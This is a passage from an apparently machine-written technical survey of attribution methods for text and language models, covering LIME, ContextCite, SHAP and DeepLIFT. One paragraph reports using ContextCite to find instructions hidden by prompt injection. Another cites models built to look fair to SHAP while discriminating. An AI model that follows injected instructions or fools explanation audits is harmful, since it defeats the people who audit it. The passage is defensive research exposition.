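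Results on new data support this diagnosis. Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages for each class and compared the classifier with one they trained after manually removing many such words. The second classifier was less accurate on the newsgroup test (88.6% against 94.0%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0% against 57.3%), so choosing by newsgroup accuracy alone would have selected the one that did worse on new data.

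Ribeiro and colleagues tested faithfulness more directly with models whose workings they knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, limiting each model to at most ten words per review, and counted how many of those words each attribution method recovered. LIME found more than 90% on average for both types of model. A greedy method, which removes the most influential word at each step until the prediction changes, did much worse than LIME on the trees. They explain that changing one word at a time often has no effect on a tree's prediction. This result supports LIME's advantage over single-word erasure when words depend on each other, but the test didn't check whether LIME's scores for the words were the right size.

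Their user studies asked whether people could make use of the explanations:

- **Choosing a classifier.** People recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, compared the original and cleaned newsgroup classifiers using explanations of at most six words for each of six posts. There were 100 participants per condition. Most chose the better classifier in every condition, and LIME led to better choices than the greedy method.
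- **Improving a classifier.** Participants marked words that the classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it without them. Ten people began the process, and three rounds produced 250 classifiers. When LIME explained a varied selection of posts, participants removed about 200 words on average in under 11 minutes, and accuracy on the web pages improved.
- **Finding a flaw.** The researchers deliberately trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

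The wolf study had no comparison group that saw another type of explanation, so it can't show that LIME itself caused the improvement. All three studies also used classifiers with obvious faults. They show that LIME can help people notice such faults, but provide little information about cases where the evidence is spread over many redundant words.

### Instability and how to check for it

LIME chooses its copies at random, so two runs on the same text can give different scores. *Green LIME* (2025) identifies this instability as the most frequent criticism of the method. Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable because LIME then chooses the same copies each time, but it doesn't make the scores more accurate, and it makes the variation harder to notice.

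LIME's results vary more for some texts than for others. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on each of several newsgroup posts and recorded which words it selected. For one post about cryptography, it consistently selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". For another post, almost none of the selected words were clearly connected to the topic, although the classifier was 92% accurate overall. As with the "Posting" example, the problem may lie in the classifier, since LIME can be faithful to a model and still select words that seem meaningless to people.

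Longer texts need more copies because each word's effect is harder to separate from the effects of the others. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) used LIME on pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens. With 5,000 copies, the explanations changed from run to run, and became stable only at about 50,000. The extra copies raised the time per report from a few seconds to a few minutes. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) notes that earlier studies had used as few as 500 copies, and recommends choosing the number separately for each dataset.

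The simplest check is to run LIME several times with different seeds. *S-LIME* (2021) compares the top words from 20 runs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of words two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. This index ignores the order of the words. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) compares rankings instead, by averaging the rank correlation $\rho$ over all pairs of $R$ runs:

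$$\text{consistency} = \frac{2}{R(R-1)} \sum_{a<b} \rho\big(w^{(a)}, w^{(b)}\big)$$

Here $w^{(a)}$ is the list of scores from run $a$. A value near 1 means the runs rank the words in almost the same order. If the value is low, the user should increase the number of copies before interpreting the scores.

Consistent scores can still be wrong, because using more copies reduces only random variation, not errors from a bad kernel width or a poor stand-in for absent words. *GLIME* (2023) found that different stand-ins often led LIME to pick different top features, even with more than 2,000 copies.

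A second check is whether the weighted sum predicts the model's outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend measuring this on the altered copies and showing the result to the user. Copies left out of the fit give a better test, because a weighted sum with many coefficients can match the data it was fitted to by chance. In the equally weighted fit for "dull boring tedious", the weighted sum explains only 43% of the variation in the output, a clear sign of word dependencies.

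However, a small prediction error can be misleading when the kernel is narrow. With the default width, the error for those three words is almost zero because the output is 1 for nearly all the copies with much weight, so the formula can predict it well while scoring each word close to 0. As with leave-one-out, running the model on the empty text reveals the problem, because the scores don't add up to the drop in output. Repeating the fit with a wider kernel would then show which words are responsible for the drop.

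### ContextCite

ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method for scoring parts of a prompt, usually sentences, applies the same idea to language models. For each altered prompt, it keeps or deletes each sentence with equal probability and measures how likely the model is to produce its original response. It then uses Lasso to fit a linear model that predicts the logit of that probability, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit, from which sentences were kept. Each sentence's coefficient is its score. All the altered prompts have equal weight, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe ContextCite as roughly LIME with a uniform kernel.

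The method's main practical advantage is that it needs few model runs. In one example, it used 32 altered prompts to score 98 sentences. Ordinary regression could not estimate 98 coefficients from 32 results, but Lasso can if most of the coefficients are zero. The number of runs needed then grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, and only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that most responses did depend on few sentences. An explanation still takes about 32 times as much computation as the response itself, although the altered prompts can be run in parallel and the same runs can explain every sentence of the response.

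"ContextCite: Attributing Model Generation to Context" tested its method on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two for answering questions and one for summarising news, with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. The tests measured how much the response's log-probability fell when the top-scoring sentences were removed, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. With just 32 runs, ContextCite consistently matched or beat leave-one-out, the gradient norm, attention weights and a measure of similarity in meaning. It also found more influential sentences than a version with the Shapley kernel, especially when there were few runs. Both tests favour methods that predict the effects of deletions, which ContextCite is fitted to predict.

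A more independent test used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model will read. ContextCite gave the hidden instruction the top score in 90 of 91 successful attacks of one type on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 computer-generated ones. In one apparent miss, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite gave the top score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model still refused after the researchers removed the attack, so that sentence probably caused the refusal.

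Equal weights help ContextCite detect redundancy between two or three sentences, but not between many. Suppose an output is 1 if any of $k$ identical sentences is present and 0 otherwise. In an equally weighted fit over all subsets, each sentence scores $1/2^{k-1}$, which is 0.5 for two sentences, 0.25 for three and 0.002 for ten. With ten, there is a 3% chance that any of 32 altered prompts lacks them all, so the model's output would probably never change. LIME's rule for choosing how many words to delete produces more altered copies with large deletions. In a long text, about one altered copy in eleven would lack all ten redundant words. Each word would then score about 0.045 if all altered copies had equal weight, so the way a method draws its samples matters as much as the kernel.

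Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting aside a few altered prompts to test the fitted formula before trusting its scores. If the text is highly redundant, some of these prompts need to lack most of their sentences, because prompts missing a random half would rarely reveal the formula's errors.

### Successors and alternatives

ContextCite has to fit a new formula for every response. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid this with a method called AT2. It uses the weights of the model's attention heads, the units that carry out attention in parallel. A sentence's score is a weighted sum of the attention it receives:

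$$a_i = \sum_{h} \theta_h \, A_h(i)$$

Here $A_h(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to sentence $i$ while the model writes the response, and $\theta_h$ is how much AT2 relies on that head. AT2 learns $\theta_h$ once, from random deletions on a set of training examples. It can then score a new response without any deletions, because the model has already computed the attention weights. AT2 performed about as well as methods that make many deletions for each response, with a fraction of the computation. It can also score the intermediate reasoning that some models write before they answer.

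*Tokengeist* applies the same fitting step to longer inputs, using ContextCite on conversations with AI agents, with 64 altered prompts for a median of 77 sentences. Because there are fewer prompts than sentences, the result depends heavily on Lasso's tendency to set many scores to zero. Lasso could also do this to sentences whose scores are small because they are redundant, so a zero is weak evidence that a sentence had no effect.

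*Attributing Response to Context* (2025) argues that ContextCite's linear formula misses nonlinear effects and that fitting it takes hundreds of model runs. It instead directly measures how much the model's output probabilities change when part of the context is removed. Liaw and colleagues also object that linear fits miss nonlinear effects, and add that these fits have no accuracy guarantee. Their own method has one, but only for leave-one-out scores. Direct measurement is more exact than a linear fit, but removing only one sentence at a time still misses redundancy.

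*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores single tokens because one sentence can contain several facts. It builds a simple predictor that finds places in the context resembling the current point in the response, then uses the tokens that follow those places to predict the next token. It can then calculate each token's exact Shapley value for this predictor without running the language model on altered prompts. TokenShapley was 11 to 23% more accurate than competing methods at finding the right evidence in two tests. However, its scores explain the simple predictor, which may not use the context the way the language model does.

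Trinh and colleagues compared several of these methods on their cybersecurity questions, using Llama-3-8B without extra training. They measured how much of the benefit of six passages remained when the model saw only the three top-scoring passages, and how much disappeared when they removed those three. TracLLM combines a search through the context with scores similar to leave-one-out, and AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out directly.

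| Method | Benefit kept with only the top three | Benefit lost without the top three |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 63% | 50% |
| TracLLM | 75% | 38% |
| AttriBoT | 50% | 38% |
| TokenShapley | 30% | 6% |

TokenShapley's low figures are consistent with the concern that it explains a different predictor. The gap between ContextCite and TracLLM is too unreliable to show which is better. Removing TracLLM's top passage alone eliminated 75% of the benefit, twice as much as removing its top three, although removing more evidence should normally eliminate more of it.

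## SHAP: averaging a word's effect over all subsets

LIME's scores depend on which altered copies the software draws and how it weights them, and LIME has no principle for choosing either. SHAP bases both choices on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s as a fair way to divide what a group of players earns together. In an attribution, the players are the words and the earnings are the target score.

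### Orderings and subsets

We can start with an empty text and add its words one at a time, running the model after each addition. A word's Shapley value is the change in the target score when we add that word, averaged over all possible orderings of the words.

Lundberg and Lee illustrate this with a sickness score for two symptoms, fever and cough. The score is 0 with neither symptom, 5 with either one alone, and 2 with both. For a patient who has both, there are two orderings:

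| Order | Change from fever | Change from cough |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | +5 | −3 |
| Cough, then fever | −3 | +5 |
| Average | +1 | +1 |

SHAP gives each symptom +1, and the two values add up to 2, the full change in the score from no symptoms to both. Leave-one-out gives each symptom −3, because removing either one raises the score from 2 to 5. For a two-word text with the same scores, LIME with its default kernel would give each word almost the same −3, because the kernel gives almost no weight to the copy with both words removed.

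Many orderings place the same words before a given word, so the average can also run over subsets. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ words and $v(S)$ the target score when only the words in $S$ are present. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$. With three words, it is 1/3 for the empty subset, 1/6 for each subset containing one other word, and 1/3 for the subset containing both. A word is equally likely to be in any position, so the average always includes contexts where nearly all the other words are missing.

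Those contexts reveal redundancy. In "dull boring tedious", where any one of the words is enough for an output of 1, only the first word added changes the output. Each word comes first in a third of the orderings and scores 1/3, so the scores add up to 1. LIME's equally weighted scores of 1/4 added up to only 0.75. Ten identical sentences would score 0.1 each, compared with 0.002 in an equally weighted fit over all subsets. In Mardaoui and Garreau's restaurant review, where the prediction requires either "food" or both "about" and "everything", "food" gets 2/3 and the other two get 1/6 each.

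*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) proved that leave-one-out scores can't be Shapley values except in a degenerate case. But because Shapley values average a word's effect over subsets, they can hide how words depend on each other. Two words score 0.5 each whether either is enough for an output of 1 or the model needs both. Distinguishing these cases takes a separate measure of interaction.

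### The uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee's main argument for Shapley values is that no other scores have three desirable properties:

- **Local accuracy.** The scores add up to the target score minus its value for an empty input. This is completeness under another name.
- **Missingness.** A feature that is absent from the input scores zero.
- **Consistency.** If the model changes so that a word's effect grows or stays the same whatever other words are present, the word's score does not fall.

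Their theorem states that Shapley values are the only additive scores with all three. LIME's usual settings therefore violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found a gap in the theorem. Suppose a model multiplies three inputs that all equal 1 and count as 0 when absent. If we always add the inputs in the same order and credit each with the change it makes, the last input gets 1 and the others get 0, because the product stays at 0 until all three are present. This method has the theorem's three properties, but the Shapley values are 1/3 each. The theorem also needs a fourth property, symmetry, which gives two inputs the same score if they have the same effect in every context. Few people would object to adding it, so the gap matters little in practice.

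A much more important limitation is that the theorem doesn't specify $v(S)$. It shows how to divide a change in output among the words given the output for every subset, but not what should replace the missing words. Each replacement defines a different $v$ with its own unique Shapley values, so two people can correctly calculate "SHAP values" for the same prediction and get different numbers. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that having so many versions makes the uniqueness result meaningless.

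### The 2017 user studies

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether Shapley values match the way people assign credit. They recruited participants online, explained a scoring rule, and asked them to divide the result among its inputs. Thirty people divided the sickness score. Another 52 divided a profit shared by three men, which depended on the highest number of questions any one of them answered correctly. The men answered 5, 4 and 0 correctly, so the profit was \$5. The Shapley values are \$3, \$2 and \$0, because the second man's 4 adds to the profit only in orderings where he comes before the first. In both studies, people's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

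This is weak evidence for using SHAP on text. The rules had two or three inputs and the participants knew how they worked, whereas nobody knows how a language model combines 300 tokens. The instructions also asked participants to divide up a total, which favours methods whose scores add up to that total. Lundberg and Lee show only the most common answer to each question, so readers can't tell how much the participants disagreed.

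Later studies of people using SHAP for real decisions had less encouraging results. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) reviews several of them. Kaur and colleagues found that many data scientists misunderstood the SHAP software's output but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use. Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct.

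### Cost and error

Running the model on all $2^n$ subsets is easy for six paragraphs, which have only 64 subsets, but impossible for the words of a 100-word review, so SHAP values are estimated from a sample of subsets.

Shapley value sampling draws $m$ random orderings of the words and averages each word's effect on the output over them. Each ordering of an $n$-word text needs about $n$ model runs, so 25 orderings of a 100-word text take about 2,500. The changes within one ordering always add up to the full change in output, so completeness holds after a single ordering and can't be used to estimate the sampling error.

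That error shrinks slowly as the number of orderings $m$ grows. If a word's change has standard deviation $\sigma$ across orderings, the standard error of its score is $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. Suppose ten of a document's 100 sentences contain the same fact, and any one of them is enough for an output of 1. Each of those ten sentences has a true score of 0.1, with a standard error of 0.06 after 25 orderings. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 900 orderings, or about 90,000 model runs.

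Kernel SHAP estimates the same values by regression. Like LIME, it fits a weighted sum of the words to the model's outputs on altered copies, but it gives a copy that keeps $s$ of the $n$ words the weight

$$\pi(s) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

For the full text and the empty one, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. The fit must therefore match the model exactly on both, so the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the two. In a text of ten words, a copy with one word or nine has a weight of 0.1, while a copy with five has a weight of 0.0014. LIME's default kernel gives more weight to copies close to the full text, but Kernel SHAP gives nearly empty copies the same weight as nearly full ones. A fit to all $2^n$ copies returns the exact Shapley values.

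On two small decision trees, Lundberg and Lee found that Kernel SHAP needed fewer model runs than sampled orderings for the same accuracy. Its record on text is worse. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, explained BERT's predictions for 500 restaurant reviews from Yelp and 500 sentence pairs from MNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They repeated each explanation with five random seeds and compared the rankings:

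| Method | Rank correlation, Yelp | Top-5 words shared, Yelp | Seconds per text, Yelp | Rank correlation, MNLI | Seconds per text, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 25 runs | 0.04 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| Kernel SHAP, 200 runs | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3 | 0.24 | 2 |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 runs | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 | 0.52 | 20 |
| Kernel SHAP, 8,000 runs | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 | 0.76 | 89 |
| 25 sampled orderings | 0.84 | 3.4 | 184 | 0.75 | 128 |

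With 200 runs, a common setting, two explanations of the same Yelp review shared only about one of their top five words. Rankings were less stable for longer texts, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that single words and short phrases can strongly affect a label, so a sample that happens to miss the important combinations gives a different explanation.

Judging an estimate by its average squared error can be misleading. For Kernel SHAP with 25 runs, the average squared difference between seeds rounded to 0.00, yet the rankings from different seeds were almost unrelated. As with LIME, comparing the top words from different seeds is a better test.

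Partition SHAP, which the SHAP software normally uses for text, needs fewer model runs because it restricts the subsets. It arranges neighbouring tokens in a tree, so that words form phrases and phrases form clauses. It first divides the credit between the two largest groups, then within each group, down to single tokens. While it divides one group, it keeps or removes each of the other groups it has already separated as a whole. With a balanced tree, the number of runs grows with the square of the length, at about $\tfrac{2}{3}n^2$. A text of 16 tokens takes 172 runs, compared with 65,536 for exact Shapley values, and a text of 64 tokens takes 2,732.

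The results are Owen values, which differ from Shapley values because they depend on how the tree groups the words. If "dull" and "boring" form one group and "tedious" another, each group gets half the credit, so the words score 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 instead of 1/3 each. If the budget runs out before the program reaches single tokens, the tokens in an undivided group share its credit equally, so a row of identical scores for neighbouring words often means that the program stopped early. A budget of 500 runs can fully divide only about 27 tokens. Partition SHAP gives the same scores every time, but this shows only that they have no random error.

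A faster option is to train a second model to predict the scores. Yang and colleagues did this with as few as 5,000 texts for which they had already estimated Shapley values. Their model takes less than 50 milliseconds per text, about 60 times faster than Kernel SHAP with 200 runs. In the dissertation *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), Yang reports that the model's scores were more faithful than those from Kernel SHAP with 200 runs but less faithful than those from the slower methods. Explaining a different classifier requires collecting new scores and training the second model again.

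### What an absent feature stands for

Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's average output given the known features. For features that are correlated, this definition has two readings that lead to different scores:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big] \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

Conditional SHAP averages the model's output over the cases in which the features in $S$ have their actual values. Interventional SHAP also keeps those values but fills in the remaining features, $\bar S$, independently of them, which breaks any correlation between $S$ and $\bar S$.

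A small model shows the difference. Let $f = x_1$, and let $x_2$ always equal $x_1$, with each being 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The model ignores $x_2$. At (1, 1):

| Known features | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Score for $x_1$** | **0.25** | **0.5** |
| **Score for $x_2$** | **0.25** | **0** |

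Conditional SHAP gives $x_2$ half the credit because learning that $x_2$ is 1 reveals that $x_1$ is also 1, but interventional SHAP gives it none, since changing $x_2$ does not affect the output. Similarly, if a classifier's output depends only on "Francisco", conditional SHAP would also credit "San", because "Francisco" so often follows it.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) that interventional SHAP is correct, because dropping a feature is an intervention on the model's input, not an observation about the world. This contradicts Lundberg and Lee's definition but supports most of their software. Kernel SHAP assumes that features are independent to simplify the calculation, so it computes the interventional version. Janzing and colleagues therefore warn against "improving" the software by making it conditional.

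According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional SHAP for risk management, because interventional SHAP tests a model on combinations of features that never occur and can give correlated features implausibly large scores. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in general, because interventional scores describe the model while conditional scores describe relationships in the data. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) gives the example of gene expression in patients with a type of blood cancer, where conditional SHAP identified more of the genes that mattered. A biologist in this case uses the model to learn about the disease.

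The word "interventional" can mislead, because the usual version intervenes only on the model's inputs and ignores how features cause one another in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points this out and uses "causal" only for Shapley values that account for those relationships.

For most text attribution, the question is what the model used, so the interventional version is the better choice. Its serious weakness, which Kumar and colleagues note, is that it runs the model on inputs unlike anything in the training data, so the scores partly reflect how the model behaves in situations that never arise. They cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated illegally on real cases but not on Kernel SHAP's artificial ones, so the explanations looked fair. A review with half its words missing is also an artificial input, and Feng and colleagues' experiments showed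 that a model can be very confident about such inputs.

Conditional SHAP avoids unnatural texts in principle, but it requires the average output over all plausible texts that contain the known words. This is hard to estimate because few real texts share more than a handful of words in the same places. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the extreme case, where no other example in the dataset shares any feature value with the input. Any single feature then identifies the input, so the first feature in each ordering gets all the credit, and every feature ends up with the same score. They produced this result by adding a tiny amount of noise to the medical records of 442 diabetes patients. A language model could fill in the missing words instead, but then the scores would depend on both models, and an error in the language model could be mistaken for a property of the model being explained.

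### Objections and replies

Sundararajan and Najmi object most strongly to giving credit to features that the model does not use. In one of their examples, the model squares $y$ and does not use $x$, but a rare case in the data has high values of both. Conditional SHAP divides the difference from the average output, 22.5, equally between $x$ and $y$. An auditor using conditional SHAP to check whether a loan model uses a protected characteristic could wrongly conclude that it does. In the diabetes data, a linear model used only three of the ten features, but conditional SHAP gave nonzero scores to the other seven.

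Their solution, Baseline Shapley, replaces every absent feature with its value in one fixed baseline input, so $v(S) = f(x_S; b_{N \setminus S})$. A feature that the model ignores then always scores zero. Baseline Shapley also has its own uniqueness theorem, whose conditions apply to the model itself rather than to a $v$ chosen beforehand. One condition is that raising a feature's value can't lower its score if the model's output never falls as that feature rises.

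Integrated gradients satisfies a different set of conditions, and the two methods can disagree even with the same baseline. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, while Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. They also disagree about the minimum of the two inputs, where Baseline Shapley splits the credit evenly. (Sundararajan and Najmi print Baseline Shapley scores of 2.5 and −1.5 for the minimum at (5, 1), but their definition gives 0.5 each.) Baseline Shapley suits text better because words are either present or absent, and it never needs a partly present word, although it runs the model on mixtures of the text and the baseline.

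Kumar and colleagues show that the scores depend on what counts as one feature. When they add an exact copy of a feature to a dataset, the scores of the other features change, even though the model's predictions stay the same. Tokenization can also change the scores. Suppose "dull" and "boring" are each enough for a negative label, so each scores 1/2. If the tokenizer splits "boring" into two pieces that have an effect only together, "dull" rises to 2/3 and the pieces get 1/6 each, so "boring" loses a third of its credit because it was split. Treating whole words or phrases as units before the calculation prevents this, but adding up token scores afterwards does not.

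Kumar and colleagues also question the axioms. Additivity requires that the scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of their separate scores. This makes sense for linear models, but they see no reason to require it of others. If a model multiplies its inputs, and each input averages zero and varies independently, every input gets an equal share of the output, regardless of the input's size. One reply is that equal shares are correct for what Shapley values measure. Replacing any one input with zero makes the whole product zero, so all the inputs are equally necessary. The result is misleading only if the user wants to know which input to change.

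A Shapley value does not show how changing a feature would affect the output, even for a single input. Kumar and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the average output is 0. At $x = 1$, the output is 2 and the Shapley value is +2. Any change to $x$ would lower the output, although the positive Shapley value might suggest that raising $x$ would increase it. A writer who wants to flip a classifier's label should test specific edits instead.

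Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva reject Shapley values on logical grounds. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can be nonzero for irrelevant features and zero for relevant ones, sometimes both for the same prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the argument to functions of any number of yes-or-no variables.

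The simplest case has two inputs. Let $f$ be 1 if either input is 1, let all four combinations be equally likely, and explain the prediction at (1, 0). Here $x_1 = 1$ guarantees the output by itself, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. But $x_2$ still gets a nonzero Shapley value, because the average output is 0.75 when neither input is known and 0.5 when only $x_2 = 0$ is known. The Shapley values are 0.375 for $x_1$ and −0.125 for $x_2$.

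A word can have a Shapley value of 0 even if the model uses it, because its effects can cancel across orderings. If the sickness score were 0 for neither symptom, 1 for fever alone, 3 for cough alone and 2 for both, adding fever before cough would raise the score by 1, and adding it after cough would lower the score by 1. Fever's Shapley value is the average of these changes, so it would be 0.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the problem to subsets that should not count. By 2025, Marques-Silva and co-authors had turned to repairing the method. They kept Shapley's formula but changed $v(S)$, for example to 1 if the features in $S$ guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example above, $x_1$ would then score 1 and $x_2$ would score 0.

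The dispute is largely about what "important" should mean. The −0.125 correctly reflects that $x_2 = 0$ is evidence against an output of 1 when $x_1$ is unknown. It would be wrong only if read as a claim that the prediction depends on $x_2$. The guarantee is a clear standard for small decision trees, but it is of little use for text, because hardly any set of words fixes a neural network's output whatever the other words are. It is best to read a Shapley value as an average effect over many contexts, and to test separately whether the prediction stays the same without the word.

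### Shapley values for language models

With only a few units of text, users can look at every subset themselves. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, apply Baseline Shapley to financial text and give an example with two words. They used BART-Large-MNLI, a language model that can sort text into categories without special training, to assign a lending company to an industry:

| Description of the company | Technology | Finance |
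|---|---|---|
| "a leading marketplace" | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| "a leading AI marketplace" | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| "a leading lending marketplace" | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| "a leading AI lending marketplace" | 0.56 | 0.33 |

For the technology category, "AI" scores 0.55 and "lending" −0.22. For finance, "AI" scores −0.31 and "lending" 0.48. Unlike these averages, the table shows that the effect of "AI" depends on whether "lending" is present. "AI" lowers the finance probability by 0.49 when "lending" is present, but by only 0.13 when it is absent, because the probability is then already low.

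Chen and Guo also explained the sentiment scores of FinBERT, a version of BERT trained on financial text. In a report of "strong earnings for this quarter", the word "strong" received 0.95 and "earnings" 0.05. When they replaced "strong" with "stable", the overall score fell only from 0.94 to 0.87, but "stable" received 0.57 and "earnings" 0.34. "Strong" is positive almost regardless of what follows, whereas the effect of "stable" depends more on its noun. Chen and Guo prove that Baseline Shapley never gives a word a negative score if replacing its baseline with that word never lowers the output, whatever the other words are. The proof does not establish that a given model meets this condition.

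For longer documents, Chen and Guo asked GPT-5.2 to rate the risk described in companies' annual reports from 0 to 10, treating the text under each heading as one unit. The 2022 report of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, has six risk headings and therefore only 64 subsets. GPT-5.2 gave it an average score of 10.0. Over 30 repetitions, credit risks received 4.04 points on average, market and liquidity risks 2.75, and general risks 0.22. Chen and Guo take this as a sign that the method found the causes of the collapse.

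The evidence for that is weak. The bank failed mainly because rising interest rates reduced the value of its investments while depositors withdrew their money, which fits the second-ranked heading better than the first. GPT-5.2 may also have known about the collapse from its training data. It also gave an average of 10.0 to Wells Fargo, which did not collapse, so the score had reached its ceiling for both banks. The narrow confidence intervals, about ±0.1 for credit risks, measure only the variation between repetitions.

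When a language model writes a free-form answer, users must also choose which number to divide among the words of the prompt. TokenSHAP, which Goldshmidt and Horovicz introduced in 2024, removes tokens from the prompt, generates new answers, and measures how similar they are to the original. This works for models that output only text. But every subset requires a new answer, and the similarity can fall even when the new answer only rewords the original. Users who can access log-probabilities can avoid both problems by dividing the log-probability of a fixed response instead.

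Despite its similar name, TokenShapley divides the credit for the output of its own simple predictor, not the language model's. Xiao and colleagues can calculate exact values because this predictor depends only on the places in the context most similar to the current point in the answer. The running time therefore grows with the square of the context's length instead of doubling with each added token.

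*Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (Nan, Wen et al., 2026) uses Shapley values to improve a language model's probability estimates. To predict whether a patient will have a stroke, its method, PRISM, describes two versions of the patient in one prompt, one with a factor such as "Age = 79" and one without it. The model estimates a probability for each, and PRISM takes the difference between their log-odds. A factor's score is the average of these differences over random orderings of the factors. PRISM adds up the scores and converts the total back into a probability. These new estimates were more accurate than the model's direct answers. Because the probabilities a language model writes down are noisy, completeness doesn't hold, and the scores explain PRISM's new estimate rather than the model's original answer.

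Nan and colleagues also found that how a factor is marked absent can distort its score. When a prompt lists a patient's blood pressure or heart disease as "unknown", the model may overestimate the risk just because information is missing. They therefore give absent factors the values of a reference patient, for instance one aged 40. The score for "Age = 79" then measures the effect of being 79 rather than 40.

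## DeepLIFT: passing differences from a baseline back through the network

Kernel SHAP and sampled orderings can measure a word's effect only by running the model again without it, so they need many runs. DeepLIFT instead runs the network once on the text and once on a baseline, and records every neuron's value in both runs. It then works backwards from the output, dividing the difference in each neuron's value among the neurons that feed into it. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however long the text is.

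### Multipliers and the chain rule

Let $\Delta x$ be a neuron's value on the text minus its value on the baseline. For a neuron $t$ with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, DeepLIFT gives each input a contribution $C_i$ such that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i = \Delta t$$

This is completeness, applied to one neuron instead of the whole network. Dividing a contribution by the input's own change gives the multiplier:

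$$m_{x_i \to t} = \frac{C_i}{\Delta x_i}$$

A multiplier resembles a derivative, but it describes the whole change from the baseline to the text instead of a tiny change at the text. If an input is 4 above its baseline value and contributes 2 to the change in the output, its multiplier is 2/4, or 0.5.

Multipliers combine across layers as derivatives do. If $x_i$ affects $t$ through a layer of neurons $y_1, y_2, \dots$, then

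$$m_{x_i \to t} = \sum_j m_{x_i \to y_j}\, m_{y_j \to t}$$

This chain rule preserves completeness. The contributions to each $y_j$ add up to $\Delta y_j$, and the contributions of all the $y_j$ add up to $\Delta t$, so

$$\sum_i m_{x_i \to t}\,\Delta x_i = \sum_j m_{y_j \to t} \sum_i m_{x_i \to y_j}\,\Delta x_i = \sum_j m_{y_j \to t}\,\Delta y_j = \Delta t$$

At the input layer of a text model, each dimension of a token's embedding has its own multiplier. The token's attribution is the dot product $a_i = m_i \cdot (x_i - b_i)$, where $b_i$ is its baseline embedding. These multipliers depend on the multipliers for single operations, for which Shrikumar and colleagues define three rules.

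### The Linear and Rescale rules

The Linear rule applies to neurons that compute a weighted sum, $y = c + \sum_i w_i x_i$. Each input's multiplier is its weight $w_i$. The constant $c$ is the same in both runs, so it cancels in the difference and gets no credit.

The Rescale rule covers activation functions, which turn one number into another. A common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. An activation has only one input, so that input must receive the whole change in the output:

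$$m_{x \to y} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}$$

On a graph of the function, this is the slope of the straight line between the baseline point and the actual point, while the gradient is the slope of the curve at the actual point. When $\Delta x$ is close to zero, the division becomes unstable, so DeepLIFT uses the gradient instead.

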